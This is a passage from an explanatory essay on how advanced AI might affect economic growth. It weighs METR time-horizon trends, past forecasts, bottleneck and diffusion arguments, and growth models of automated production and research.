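2. It can do tasks of similar length in other computer-based work, perhaps after a delay.
3. A job is a collection of such tasks, so a system that can do them all and decide what to do next can do the job.
4. The system costs less than a salary, so firms use it in place of people or in addition to them.
5. Companies can run more copies whenever they have the computers, so the supply of labour no longer depends on the number of people.

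*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls such a system a "drop-in remote worker". The idea is also an answer to Acemoglu's point that firms reorganise slowly. A firm that already knows how to employ remote workers would not need to reorganise much to use an AI that does the same job. In Acemoglu's formula, the share of exposed tasks and the share that firms find profitable to automate would then rise together. But this works only if AI can do nearly the whole job, because a firm whose AI does 80 percent of it still has to reorganise the rest.

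In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) argues that the third step may need a shorter horizon than it seems to, because most large projects can be divided into shorter tasks. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, since each action depends on the one before. A month's work is easier to split, and a team nearly always splits a project of several years into pieces done in parallel. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a large project while others did the pieces, and together they could make progress on a project of any size.

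If "reliably" means 80 percent of the time and β is 1, this requires a 50 percent horizon of about 320 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in thirteen months. But Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was only about a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. At that ratio, it would take about eighteen months, or nearly three years if the doubling time is seven months.

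Cotra doubts that the division will fully work, because people on a team rely on a shared understanding of the project that they never write down. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. Still, agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do, and she thinks these records could be enough for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

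Few forecasters have extended the argument to economic output. Cunningham divides the path into AI's capabilities, its effect on users' productivity, its adoption, the tasks people use it for, and the resulting economic changes. In October 2025, he found data on each but little theory about how they would change as AI improved. He knew of only two concrete forecasts of the economic effects of AI that can do everything people do, one by Korinek and Suh and one from Epoch AI's GATE model. People on the forecasting site Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but almost no change in economic trends.

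### Objections to the inference

METR's own researchers warn that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate any eight-hour job. Their tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and AI does worse on messier ones. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar exponential trends in other domains, including computer use and self-driving, but the length of the horizon differed between them. The researchers expect horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A system with a 27-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in another domain.

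Some of the new tests require judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, so models may improve more slowly at choosing a research direction than at programming and mathematics. Kinniment and colleagues did find some improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

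*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with records of how AI performs on research inside OpenAI and Google. Naam uses Epoch AI's index of scores on many benchmarks to estimate the horizon METR would find for each company's models. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google observes.

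If the gap stays constant, it only causes a delay. A thirty-threefold gap is about five doublings, so AI's performance on real research would trail the benchmark by about eighteen months and improve just as quickly. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish this. If the gap does keep growing, the trend in software tests will overstate both how capable AI is at real work and how fast it is improving.

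The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. Some of the tasks that researchers give an agent may be impossible, and if a quarter of them are, even a perfect system can't succeed 80 percent of the time. The gap looks smaller at lower success rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. METR's longest horizon at a similar success rate is about nine times as long, a lag of just under a year at the current pace. Udinmwen's figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and they vary greatly with the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at about 75 percent of complex programming for inference (running a trained model).

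A system that fails half the time can still save money, depending on how long it takes to find the failures. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and an AI attempt costs almost nothing. If checking the result takes an hour, the person spends that hour on every attempt and redoes the task after half of them, for an average of five hours. If checking takes four hours, the average is eight and the AI saves no time. Software with good automatic tests is close to the first case. Legal advice may be closer to the second, since a lawyer may have to repeat much of the research to find a mistake.

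Running the AI again often doesn't help. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so another attempt helps only with the mixed group. Errors also compound over a long project. If ten parts must all work and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole project succeeds only 11 percent of the time (0.8^10), unless the agents catch their own mistakes.

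METR measures a task's length by timing people who don't know the project beforehand, much like new employees or freelancers. An experienced employee may do in two hours what takes a newcomer eight, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon may match only two hours of that employee's work. Companies can give an agent their documents and old messages, but these leave out much of what an employee knows. Most jobs also involve persuading people, waiting for answers and noticing that someone has asked for the wrong thing.

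The trend is least useful for forecasting physical work. An AI that can write software for a month without help still can't repair a pipe, so forecasters need a separate trend in robotics to predict when robots will be able to do such work. Some AI insiders accept this limit, and Jack Clark bases his comparatively low growth forecast on it.

### How past forecasts have fared

In March 2025 the time horizon was one hour. If it had kept doubling every seven months, the long-run average, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. METR had also suggested that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024, which would give 32 hours. The measured horizon was 27 hours, close to the faster forecast and almost four times the slower one. The tasks changed in between, so the comparison is not exact, but the forecast based on the long-run average was much too low.

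Cotra, who now works at METR, also decided that her forecast had been much too conservative. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the following month, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR measured 27 hours, which is near her original number and far below the revised one. The revision could still be right, because METR tested only public models and used harder tasks than she had in mind, but the measurement suggests that a single impressive result can lead a forecaster to overcorrect.

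Others had expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. Progress had still sped up by around half, as the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to about 135, but this was less than those arguments implied.

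*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has looked too fast on some measures and too slow on others. Readers in a LessWrong thread that summer, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), noticed that its fastest curve put the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was still only a little over an hour the next February. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of programming, were at 75 percent when the scenario required 85. Naam finds that OpenAI's and Google's 80 percent horizons in real research are more than a hundred times shorter than the scenario's. But Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts AI's effect on the speed of AI research several months ahead of the scenario.

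Companies' own targets are harder to score. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had met it. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company chose this definition and made the measurements itself. Its agents succeeded on 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours, which suggests that they are far from dependable at such work.

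People who took rapid progress seriously have nonetheless done better than those who dismissed it. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* (2026), the journalist Dylan Matthews says he was wrong to dismiss worries about advanced AI as speculative in 2015. He finds that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 for the following year, and that their errors were mostly underestimates of AI companies' revenue. Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and it has been heading for $650 to $700 billion. Matthews chose these examples to support his case, so they are not a fair sample of AI insiders' predictions. They also concern AI and the money going into it, and people who forecast those well may not forecast GDP well. Matthews still does not expect the economy to grow by 30 percent a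 year.

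## Why might very capable AI raise growth only modestly?

Even if AI keeps improving at its recent pace and can soon do most computer-based work as well as people, many economists would still expect growth to stay in single digits, for two main reasons. If AI makes some tasks almost free while others stay slow and expensive, the slow ones limit what the economy can produce. Firms may also need decades to make full use of what AI can do.

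Economists call a task that holds back everything else a bottleneck or a weak link. Their standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, or O-rings, brittle. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of economic development, as the blog Conversable Economist recounts. Better engines could not have made up for a bad seal. Similarly, free architectural plans would make a house only slightly cheaper, because the buyer would still have to pay for land, materials and builders.

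### How easily one task replaces another

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is high for bus and train journeys, since most commuters can switch between them, but very low for drawing plans and laying bricks.

Economists usually build this into a constant-elasticity (CES) production function. For two groups of tasks with equal weight, it is:

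Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two groups of tasks, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(X₁X₂).

Suppose X₁ and X₂ both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then makes the first group of tasks 100 times more productive, while the people and machines assigned to each group stay the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 2.

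| Elasticity | Output after a 100-fold improvement | Output after an unlimited improvement | Improved tasks' share of spending (50 percent before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.35 times | almost nothing |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 1 percent |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit | 50 percent |
| 2 | 30 times | no limit | 91 percent |

When the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling, and making AI 100 times better at its tasks brings output very close to it. Further improvement at the same tasks then adds almost nothing. Output can rise much further only if AI learns some of the other tasks, or if people and machines move to them. If people and machines could move freely, output in the example would rise to 3.3 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.5.

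Acemoglu's formula holds each task's share of spending fixed, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1. It therefore gives a bigger gain from large improvements than a model with weak links would.

### Spending moves to what stays expensive

The last column of the table illustrates an effect that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Four musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn in other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and people who still want to hear them spend proportionally more on them.

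Growth slows as spending shifts away from the tasks that improve fastest. Tasks that improve by 20 percent a year add about 6 points to annual growth when they make up 30 percent of spending, but only 0.6 points once their share has fallen to 3 percent.

Computing has followed this pattern, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, because prices fell faster than use grew.

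Average income in the United States kept growing by about 2 percent a year as electricity, engines and the internet spread. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. In his slides for a talk of the same name, he raises the more pessimistic possibility that each of those earlier inventions was needed just to keep growth from slowing, and that AI will be the latest to do the same.

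### Jones and Tonetti's model

Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Jones and Tonetti later measured how much automation has contributed to growth and projected that forward.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms give a task to machines once that becomes cheaper. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but one task is a poor replacement for another. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based mainly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. The estimate in one review of those studies was 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because the estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks.

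No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

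Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But most growth came from giving machines new tasks. If firms had automated nothing more after 1950, US business would have lost 87 percent of its later TFP growth, even if machines had improved just as fast.

They then simulate two futures. In one, automation continues as it has in US business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The results have changed a little between drafts.

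| Version | Automation continues as before: income compared with trend | Computer-industry pace: yearly growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4 percent higher by 2040, 19 percent by 2060 | not included |
| March 2026 | 3 percent higher by 2040, 13 percent by 2060 | nearly 10 percent |
| Jones's talk, May 2026 | 4 percent higher by 2040, 15 percent by 2060 | 13 percent |

The widely quoted 4 percent gain comes from Jones and Tonetti's January draft. Spread over twenty years, that gain adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

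Neither simulation is a reliable forecast. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, which the United States has not sustained since. If the May version of that simulation started in 2026 instead, growth would reach 13 percent in the mid-2040s.

The slow scenario depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly firms automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their results. If firms had automated at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machine and human productivity growth would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the historical evidence that automation drives growth would disappear.

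### When growth explodes in the model

Growth in both simulations speeds up, because automation produces more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. Whether it explodes depends on the last tasks that people do:

- If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. The country is by then much richer, but it can't get richer any faster than its people get better at those tasks.
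- If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. At the computer industry's pace, income becomes infinite on paper shortly before 2060. At the historical pace, the explosion comes only after 2100.
- If the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the outcome depends on how strongly new ideas feed back into automation. The feedback is strong enough for an explosion at the computer industry's pace. At the historical pace it falls just short, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year.

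At the historical pace, these three futures look almost the same for the next 75 years, so aggregate growth figures from the coming decades could not show whether the last weak links will ever disappear.

In Epoch AI's model, by contrast, growth can exceed 30 percent once AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti find that machines already do 81 percent of tasks, yet growth is still about 2 percent. The two percentages are not comparable, because Jones and Tonetti count all the tasks machines have taken over from people in the past, while Epoch AI counts those AI takes over from now on. Still, the contrast shows that a forecast of the share of tasks automated is of little use for predicting growth without the rest of the model.

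Jones thinks AI's effect on growth could be large even if it comes slowly. In an article published in the summer of 2026, he wrote that annual growth might exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates nearly every weak link. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026, but the company first contacted him after he had finished the article, according to an author's note in Huxiu's Chinese translation.

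### Criticism of the model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January draft, Coey (2026) expects the draft to become a standard work on past automation but doubts that it will change any AI optimist's mind, because nothing in its model is specific to AI.

One objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, while real companies have most to gain from automating the bottlenecks, because spending is concentrated there. Workers receive about 60 percent of US output, roughly $18 trillion a year, so a company that could automate a tenth of their work would be competing for $1.8 trillion a year. But this incentive already existed in 1950, when workers received a similar share of output, and by Jones and Tonetti's measure the rate of automation has stayed near 2 percent a year since then, slowing slightly after 2000.

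Coey also suggests treating AI as digital workers, whose numbers companies can increase by investing. This would relieve the shortage of human labour, the main drag on growth in the model. But machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they can do. Digital workers change the result only if they can do the bottleneck tasks, and whether they can is the point in dispute.

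Coey also objects to the model's fixed parameters and structure. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make research more productive than in the past. The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It also rules out the possibility that better machines make people more productive when the two do a bottleneck task together.

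The March draft partly addresses the complaint that history is a poor guide by adding the simulation at the computer industry's pace. It does not include AI that improves itself or inventors who target bottlenecks. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the disagreement is about robotics. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably still do for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blog's author expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The remaining bottlenecks, such as energy, would then mostly not involve human labour, so a low elasticity of substitution between human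 and automated tasks would no longer matter.

The logic holds within Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth explodes once machines can do everything. The forecast of capable robots by 2030 has much weaker support. The blog extends the trend in METR's tests to physical work, but those tests consist mostly of software tasks. The blog makes a fair point about the data, which end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

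### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that an explosion is possible in theory. In the growth models that undergraduates learn, each additional machine normally adds less to output than the last, because there are too few workers to go with it. Machines that need no workers remove this limit, and "seemingly innocuous" assumptions can then produce explosive growth. Moll and Imas argue that for growth to reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years, five things would all have to be true:

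1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. This is Baumol's problem. Spending could instead move to messy jobs that AI can't fully do, to services that people value because a person provides them, or to goods that need scarce physical inputs.
3. Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value.
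5. AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

The third condition is easy to overlook because most models assume that somebody will buy whatever an economy can produce. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) makes the related criticism that nearly all economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what they would want the additional output for.

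The five conditions for a growth explosion are not independent. An AI that could automate the whole economy quickly could probably automate research too. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities therefore understates the chance that all five hold. If each had a 60 percent chance, for example, multiplying would give only 8 percent, and the true chance would be higher.

Rapid economic growth may also not require explosive growth in technology. Suppose that machines do all the work, that every $2.50 of machinery produces $1 of output a year, and that 5 percent of the machinery wears out each year. A country that invests 20 percent of its output then grows by 3 percent a year (0.20 / 2.5 − 0.05). To grow by 10 percent without better machines, it would have to invest 37.5 percent. That is a large share, but reaching it depends on saving and investment and requires no research breakthrough.

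Moll and Imas's baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent, though they stress that it is not a forecast. That is slightly below the 5.4 percent in the middle of Anthropic's three scenarios, and about twice what Jones and Tonetti find if automation continues as before. So people who agree that weak links matter can still disagree about whether growth will double.

### How long new technologies take to spread

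Growth also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to wide and effective use. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. That lag has fallen to an average of less than 20 years for technologies invented since the 1950s, such as the personal computer and the internet. These figures cover only a technology's arrival in a country, and effective use throughout the economy takes longer.

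Factory electrification shows how long a new technology can take to spread. US factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told the Senate's banking committee. Rinehart quotes the historian Paul David, who called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Jones says electricity and computers each took 50 years to change the economy. He also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after they completed a US military research agency's desert race in 2005.

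Delay matters because the same total gain produces very different growth rates. Suppose that AI eventually doubles output.

| Time until the full gain | Points added to yearly growth, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.2 |
| 20 years | 3.5 |
| 50 years | 1.4 |

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so growth would be faster than this in the middle years and slower at either end.

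AI could spread faster than earlier technologies. Factories had to buy motors and rebuild their floors to use electricity, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. People can instruct it in ordinary language, so they need less training. Developers can also improve it for every customer at once, and AI may be able to help fit itself into a firm's systems.

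Other parts of the process may not speed up. Firms still have to reorganise, as Acemoglu argues, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* gives the same explanation for past delays. A hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses has to settle who is liable for mistakes, get regulators' approval and persuade doctors and patients to trust the results. Somebody also has to build the factories that make robots. Rapid progress may even lead firms to wait, since a firm that reorganises around this year's AI may have to do so again next year.

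Slow diffusion delays the gains from AI, while weak links limit their size until AI can do more tasks. A forecaster who expects slow diffusion but no weak links should predict modest growth for some years and much faster growth later.

### What half a point a year implies

Cunningham gives the strongest reply to the low forecasts. An extra 0.5 percentage points of growth a year would, after 20 years, leave the economy about 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Someone who forecasts that much growth, and also expects AI to match people within those 20 years, is predicting that human-level AI will have only that small an effect.

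For comparison, the Bennett School of Public Policy estimates that broadband added about one percentage point a year to US growth in the late 1990s. Human-level AI would add only half as much in a typical year, though the boost from broadband did not last 20 years.

Jones and Tonetti's formula helps to show what a person would have to believe. If AI does tasks that account for a share s of the economy, in unlimited amounts and for free, output is multiplied by:

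(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy. With their elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by about 19 percent (their paper gives 18 percent).

In this calculation, the people who used to do the cognitive work in effect stop working. The table's last column shows the result if all of them move to the remaining human tasks and produce as much value there as in their old jobs, without additional machines. That is a generous assumption, since a lawyer, for example, would have to produce as much value on a building site as in court.

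| Elasticity | Gain if displaced workers do nothing else | Gain if they all do other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 percent (0.5 points a year over 20 years) | 30 percent (1.3 points) |
| 0.3 | 19 percent (0.9 points) | 48 percent (2.0 points) |
| 0.5 | 50 percent (2.0 points) | 100 percent (3.5 points) |

Cunningham's 10 percent is close to the lowest figure here. An elasticity of 0.2 is plausible, and Bayesian Investor gives it as the value in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper that the blog discusses. But to arrive at half a point a year, one must also assume that AI is limited to desk work while robots improve little, that displaced workers contribute almost nothing elsewhere, and that unlimited cognitive work does little to speed up research. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, since scientists and engineers do cognitive work and their ideas make every other task more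 productive.

If displaced workers find other useful work, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 is 2 percentage points a year. That would raise growth from its present 2 percent to about 4 percent, the lower end of Moll and Imas's baseline. This figure doesn't include any contribution from robots or faster research.

Someone could also expect AI to add only half a point a year to growth because its effects will take time to arrive. If AI reaches human level in year 15 and firms then need decades to reorganise, output in year 20 might well be only 10 percent higher, with most of the gain still to come. This is roughly Jones's position. He thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and that its effects can still be large even if they take 30 years to arrive instead of five.

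## When do economic models predict explosive growth?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links hold growth down only while people still have to do some of the work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes, and most standard growth models give the same result. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews these models and examines two ways AI could speed up growth. AI could replace workers in making goods and services, including more machines, or replace researchers in finding new ideas.

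Labour limits output today because rich economies can add machines much faster than they can add people. Lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive.

### Machines that build machines

If a machine can do anything a worker can, the simplest model of production is:

Y = AK + BL

Y is yearly output, K is the value of all machines, L is the number of workers, A is the output per dollar of machinery, and B is the output per worker. If the country invests a share s of its output in new machines and a share d of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines changes by sY − dK a year. Once machines produce nearly everything, Y is close to AK, so machines and output both grow at a rate of sA − d a year.

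In the earlier example of an economy run by machines, s is 20 percent, A is 40 cents per dollar of machinery and d is 5 percent, so the formula gives growth of 3 percent. This growth requires no new technology, because a shortage of workers never limits what the machines produce.

Growth speeds up as new technology raises A. It is 11 percent when a dollar of machinery produces 80 cents a year, and 30 percent when it produces $1.75. But the acceleration can be slow. If A rises by 2 percent a year, it takes about 75 years to get from 40 cents to $1.75. So a model in which growth speeds up without limit can still predict ordinary growth rates for decades.

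Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find a faster path, which depends on AI workers being cheap. They use a standard production function, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, in which L counts people and AI workers alike and A stays constant. With figures for the US economy, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

An AI worker here means enough computing hardware to do one person's work. The table shows how much of its output the country would have to invest.

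| Cost of one AI worker | Share of output invested |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 9 percent |
| $15,000 | 20 percent |
| $50,000 | 46 percent |
| $150,000 | 100 percent |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing hardware equivalent to a human brain costs about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and an estimate that the brain does 10^15 operations per second. The investment needed for explosive growth is then 20 percent of output, which is ordinary for a Western country. However, the cost estimate assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, and it leaves out the robot body that a machine needs for physical work. The 20 percent figure also assumes that capital wears out slowly. If AI hardware loses a fifth of its value every year and other capital loses a twentieth, the necessary share rises to about 30 percent.

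Machines also need land, energy and minerals, which investment can't create more of. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of the economy at less than 5 percent. If that share stays at 5 percent and machines do everything else, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress (1 / 0.05). Technical progress of 1 percent a year would then support economic growth of 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent today. If the economy can't easily replace resources with machines, resources' share will rise and scarcity will eventually limit growth. Trammell and Korinek think that limit is far off, because people's total energy use is less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

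Korinek and Suh's growth forecast, which Cunningham lists as 18 percent a year, also comes from automating production. They fit a task-based model to economic data and assume the share of tasks that machines can do rises to 100 percent within 20 years. Wages rise at first, because people concentrate on fewer tasks and have more machines to help them. They later fall and stay low, because machines can replace people in any task.

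Labour can stop limiting growth even before machines can do every task. If automation advances faster than firms can build machines, people still do some of the tasks that machines could do, and each new machine replaces one worker.

### Machines that do research

Growth models usually describe research with an idea production function:

g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its yearly growth rate, R is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they make less than twice as much, because some duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas get as technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the progress the same researchers make.

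When people do the research, technology (A) can grow steadily only if research effort (R) grows fast enough for R^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Technology's growth rate is then λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If a country can't keep adding researchers, its progress slows.

Automated research removes that limit. If machines do the research, society can put a fixed share of its output into them, so R rises with output. When people still do the rest of the work, output rises in proportion to technology. Replacing R with A in the formula gives:

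g ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each advance makes the next one come sooner. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.5 and technology starts out growing by 2 percent a year. The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, and after 100 years technology in the model is infinite. No real economy can get there, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

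Automated research and automated production strengthen each other. Suppose that output is Y = A × K^α, where α is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1 percent. If the stock of machines keeps pace with output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this in place of R gives g ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β), and growth speeds up without limit if:

λ/β + α > 1

The first term is the return to research and the second is the return to machinery. If labour limits production, extra machines eventually add nothing, so α is effectively zero and the return to research alone has to exceed 1 for explosive growth. If machines do all the production, α is 1 and any positive return to research is enough.

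### How much harder ideas get

The main objection to explosive growth is that new ideas have required more and more research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), found that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. To keep income per person growing at a constant rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.5 percent a year. These data imply a return to research, λ/β, of only about one third.

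| What machines do | λ/β | α | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | does not explode |
| Research and 50 percent of production | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | does not explode |
| Research and 70 percent of production | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.03 | speeds up without limit |
| Research and 95 percent of production | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.28 | speeds up without limit |

Automating research is therefore not enough by itself, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that it becomes enough once α passes about 0.68. Their reply to the objection is that growth can still explode even if ideas keep getting harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues measured.

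The reply has a weak point in the middle rows, which assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between human and machine work. If the elasticity is lower, α falls from 0.70 towards zero as machines become plentiful, because the remaining human tasks limit output. The sum then stays above 1 only if machines keep taking over those tasks.

The Foundation for American Innovation makes a different criticism, that there is no reason to expect the measured return of one third to hold in an economy with vastly more researchers. It expects the return to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. The evidence can't rule this out, because it comes from a period when the number of human researchers grew by a few percent a year.

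Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why the return could instead be higher for machines:

- As more people have gone into research, the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that without this effect the return would be about three fifths. AI companies could run any number of copies of their best model.
- A larger research budget could pay for larger AI systems as well as more of them. Such a system might combine ideas that no single person could hold in mind.
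- Returns are much higher in computing. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve it, which suggests a return of 5. In AI software, Eth and Davidson find that the computing power needed for a given ability has roughly halved every year, while the number of AI researchers has grown more slowly. That suggests a return above 1.

A return above 1 would be enough for AI research to keep accelerating itself without any automation of production. But the estimates for chips and software attribute all progress to each field's own researchers. Chip designers also used advances from other industries, and AI researchers had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for their experiments. If those inputs contributed to the progress, the true returns are lower. AI may also need data that only the wider economy can provide, such as what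 people learn on the job. Artificial researchers, however numerous, would then have to wait for ordinary businesses to produce that data.

In some growth theories, automating research does not cause explosive growth for any measured value of the returns to research. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, adding researchers can speed up progress only to a certain point. Faster innovation also gives inventors less time to profit from each invention, so companies may invest less in research.

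Even if growth doesn't explode, automated research could cause a large temporary rise in growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about as many as there are human researchers worldwide, and the computing power of these chips has been doubling every ten months. At a return of one third, ten times as much research effort would eventually make technology 2.15 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been (10^(1/3)), which is a very large level effect.

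### Epoch AI's forecast and its authors' doubts

Epoch AI built its GATE model to connect growth in computing power with economic growth. *GATE* (2025), the model's technical paper, describes a loop. Investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and supplies more "digital workers" to do them. The additional output then pays for more investment. An imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop sets investment to make people as well off as possible over time.

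Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) predicts that growth during automation will be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year, according to the model's announcement. The widely quoted 30 percent comes from the default settings. The model assumes that AI with enough computing power can eventually do any task, and that it needs no robots to do physical work. It leaves out the slow adoption of AI, but it also leaves out all technical progress outside AI, which would make growth faster.

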